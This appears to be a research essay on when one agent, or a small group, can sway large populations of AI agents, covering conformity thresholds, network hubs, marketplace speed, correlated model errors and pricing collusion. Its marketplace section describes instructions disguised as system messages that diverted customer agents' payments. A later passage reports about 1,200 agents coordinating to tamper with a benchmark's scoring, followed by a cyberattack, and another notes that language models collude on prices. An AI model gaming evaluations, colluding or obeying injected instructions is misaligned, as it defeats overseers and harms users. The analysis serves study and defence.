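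De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, derived a formula that gives a fixed share. They showed each agent a list of all the others' opinions on a question with two sides and asked which side it supported. Let m now stand for the share on the first side minus the share on the second. Across nine models and a hundred questions, the probability that an agent chose the first side nearly always followed the curve

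½(tanh[β(m + h)] + 1),

where h is the model's own bias and β measures its conformity. With no bias and an even split, β is exactly the response slope b.

When β is above 1 and the bias is small, a majority for either side is stable. The critical ratio of committed to ordinary agents then depends only on β and h. With no bias, the formula gives about 10 committed agents per 100 ordinary ones at β = 1.5, 19 at β = 2 and 32 at β = 3. At β = 2, overturning a majority among 10,000 ordinary agents would take about 1,900 committed ones. More conformity makes an established majority harder to overturn because the ordinary agents reinforce one another's choices.

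It also makes the change last. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to a population of 50, and the 50 kept their new opinion after the committed agents were removed. On another question, where the model's bias was too strong for a second stable state, they added 225 committed agents, but the population returned to its original opinion once those agents left. Magistrali and Shani's populations, which had a slope below 1, also returned close to their original behaviour, even after 30 rounds of attack.

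A bias towards the alternative lowers the threshold. At β = 2, a bias of 0.27 reduces it to zero, and just below that bias a handful of agents might be enough. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found such cases when they extended the naming experiment to 10,000 simulated agents, with choice probabilities taken from four language models. When any agent could meet any other, the median threshold was between 10% and 44%, depending on the model and on which convention the minority attacked, except for the weaker conventions of Llama 3.1 70B, where it was 0.2%, or 20 agents. On networks where agents had unequal numbers of contacts, between 1 and 32 committed agents overturned the weaker convention for six of nine word pairs.

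Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, offer an explanation. They analysed an infinitely large population and found that for some word pairs, agreement on the weaker word is unstable, so any small departure from it grows. One persistent agent might then be enough to move a population of any size. Passaro and colleagues tested committed minorities only with 10,000 agents, so nobody knows whether 32 committed agents would still be enough among a million.

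Even then, the agent's power is limited. It can end an unstable convention, but the population moves to the word it was already inclined towards, and moving it back takes a large minority. Individuals also have less influence over which convention forms as populations grow. Flint and colleagues found that early luck often decides the outcome in small groups, but that above a certain size, populations that reach agreement always choose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000.

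An operator could find out which kind of threshold a real system has by running copies of it at two sizes, such as 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and adding committed agents to each until the convention changes. If the number required rises tenfold, the threshold is a share of the population. The copies should present information as the real system does. De Marzo (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that agents conform less as their group grows, until it can no longer agree. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), this happens because models have trouble spotting a narrow majority in a long list of opinions. Displaying the tally would probably remove that obstacle and could restore conformity.

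### Hubs and platforms

Kalai's theorem assumes that it does not matter which agent takes an action, but in a network some agents have far more contacts than others. Passaro and colleagues placed their 10,000 agents on a network where most had only a few contacts and the best connected had up to 100. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 35% when they occupied the least connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 3% when they occupied the most connected positions.

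Choosing hubs reduced the number of committed agents from about 1,600 to 260, which is still far more than one. But no agent in this network could reach more than 1% of the others. An orchestrating agent that instructs all the others, or an agent whose answers everyone copies, is in a much stronger position.

Suppose every other agent gives such an agent a weight w and the average of the rest a weight 1 − w. If the central agent raises its action by 1, each of the others ends up moving by y = b(w + (1 − w)y), which gives

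y = bw/(1 − b(1 − w)).

With b = 0.5 and w = 0.2, y is 1/6. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so the central agent has the same power over a million others as over ten.

A platform can also influence the outcome by choosing who meets whom. When Passaro and colleagues let all GPT-4o agents meet one another, "tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5% of runs. When they gave every agent four fixed partners, "short" won in at least 94.5% of runs.

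Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gives some idea of how unequal real positions are. *MoltGraph* (2026) covers 11,874 of its agents over 30 days. The top 1%, about 119 agents, accounted for 29% of all engagement. That is an average of 0.24% each, which is 29 times an equal share but still small. Their share of betweenness centrality, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others, was higher, at 46%. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

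Whether such inequality matters in a much larger network depends on how activity is distributed. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) estimates that the probability of an agent having activity y falls roughly as y^(−1.7). If this held for arbitrarily large y, the most active agent would on average produce at least 30% of all activity, however many agents joined. Real agents cannot post without limit, and judging by MoltGraph's figures, no single agent seems to come close to 30%. Still, the largest share does not necessarily shrink as more agents join.

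Moltbook's leading agents also seem to change. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) ranked agents by influence each day and found that influence became less concentrated as more agents took part, and that no lasting core formed. Influence could still be highly concentrated on any given day, but an agent that is a hub for only a day has little time to use its position.

Headcounts and follower counts are poor measures of an agent's power to move a population. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more than the others can pass for a majority. An operator could log what each agent reads before it acts and calculate the largest share that comes from any one source. Swapping two agents' actions in a test copy of the system would show whether the outcome depends on which agent takes which action.

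### Speed in an agent marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items, such as dishes from a Mexican restaurant, and features such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one.

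All the models tested accepted the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from making a better offer. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

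A business that is slightly faster than its rivals can thus win the whole order. It gains without influencing the rest of the market, so adding more businesses need not reduce the gain. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. A platform could test this by randomising the order in which some customers' agents receive proposals. If the first proposal still wins far more often than the others, the platform could collect proposals for a fixed time and deliver them together in random order.

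Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, instructions disguised as system messages often diverted every payment to the manipulator. If all customers use the same vulnerable model, text that works on one customer is likely to work on the rest, so the manipulator's gain grows with the number of customers.

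### Agents that share a model

Several of the theorems rely on independent randomness, which makes the behaviour of a large population predictable and hides the effect of any one member. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents using the same model had a correlation of 0.68. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, averaging n agents is as informative as averaging

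n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten agents with ρ = 0.68 are worth 1.4 independent agents, and even a million are worth only 1.5. With different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth 2.2 and a million worth 2.5.

Using several developers' models may help less than this suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differ. Populations of agents could therefore become less diverse as models improve.

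Correlation between agents does not by itself give any one of them more influence. Magistrali and Shani's agents were all copies of one model, yet when they faced the same alert, the variance of their average behaviour shrank in proportion to 1/n, as it would for independent agents. The copies shared a tendency to misjudge certain alerts, but the randomness in their individual choices was largely independent. An agent may have little influence whatever the shared tendency is, as with Azevedo and Budish's bidders, whose demand depends on common circumstances.

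The shared tendency makes the population harder to predict, as in Kalai and Gradwohl's television example. It also gives power to whoever controls a source that all the agents use. A false report on a website that a thousand trading agents consult can move them all at once. An operator could look for such dependence by making a harmless change to one source and counting how many agents act differently. The operator could also check whether the variance of average behaviour keeps falling as the number of agents rises, both for a fixed task and across tasks.

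### Many copies under one decision-maker

The theorems limit what a decision-maker can gain by changing one agent's action while all the others stay as they are. A company that runs a thousand agents can change all of them together, so it counts as one large player. In the n-seller market, suppose one owner controls a share s of the sellers and the rest act as price takers. By withholding output at all its sellers, the owner can raise their profit by a fraction

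s²/(1 + 2s).

An owner's incentive to manipulate depends on the share of sellers it controls, not on the total number of sellers. An owner of 1,000 sellers out of 10,000 has the same incentive as a single seller in a market of ten.

Agents with separate owners do not always make separate decisions. A developer that can alter the model or standing instructions of agents belonging to thousands of customers can change how all of them behave. Agents may also coordinate without an owner telling them to. Passaro and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and coordinated efforts to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

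Shared training raises a similar question for opponent shaping. If a thousand copies of a model learn from one pool of data, a shaper that changes the model changes every copy. But if the shaper's encounters make up only a thousandth of the pool, it may affect each copy no more than it would affect a separate learner that met it a thousandth of the time. The shaper is powerful if it can supply a large part of the pool, for example by interacting far more often than others. An auditor should therefore group agents by who can change their behaviour, and measure how much of their training data comes from each outside party.

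### Pricing algorithms, large sellers and records

The effect of numbers on collusion depends on how sellers compete. In the n-seller market, a cartel whose members can see one another's output needs only slightly more patience with a million members than with two. It is different if all sellers have the same constant unit cost and customers buy only from the cheapest. Each of n colluding sellers earns 1/n of the monopoly profit, while one that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of it for a day. If a permanent price war with no profits follows, collusion pays only if the discount factor is at least

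1 − 1/n,

which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

Pricing algorithms can learn to collude without communicating, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that nearly all studies of this concern markets with two sellers. Theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion gets harder with more firms, but there is little evidence on algorithms in large markets.

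The best-known field evidence also comes from pairs of competitors. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), margins at German petrol stations rose by 28% in local markets with two stations when both adopted pricing software. Prices did not change at stations with no local competitor. *Who Leads and Who Collects* adds that margins did not rise when only one of two stations adopted the software. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The pattern suggests that the two programs learned to respond to each other.

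Language models can also collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites experiments by Fish and others in which they did so under a range of prompts, possibly faster than older learning algorithms. But it notes that real firms use different models, private prompts and different information, and update their systems at different times, any of which might disrupt collusion.

A regulator could study how the number of sellers matters in practice by comparing margins before and after sellers adopt such software in markets with one, two, five and twenty sellers. It should count sellers with the same owner as one, and measure how much each could sell as well as how much it sells now. An agent with 1% of sales but enough capital to supply half the market is a large player, like the firm with constant costs that profits by committing to a high output.

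Online shops often show each seller's name and price, which provides the individual records that large groups need to sustain cooperation. When a rival's algorithm responds to a price cut by lowering its own price, it still punishes every seller, but a platform can punish one seller alone, for instance by moving it down the search results.

An operator can test whether individual records affect behaviour by attaching different histories to the names of two agents that act identically, then checking whether others treat them differently.
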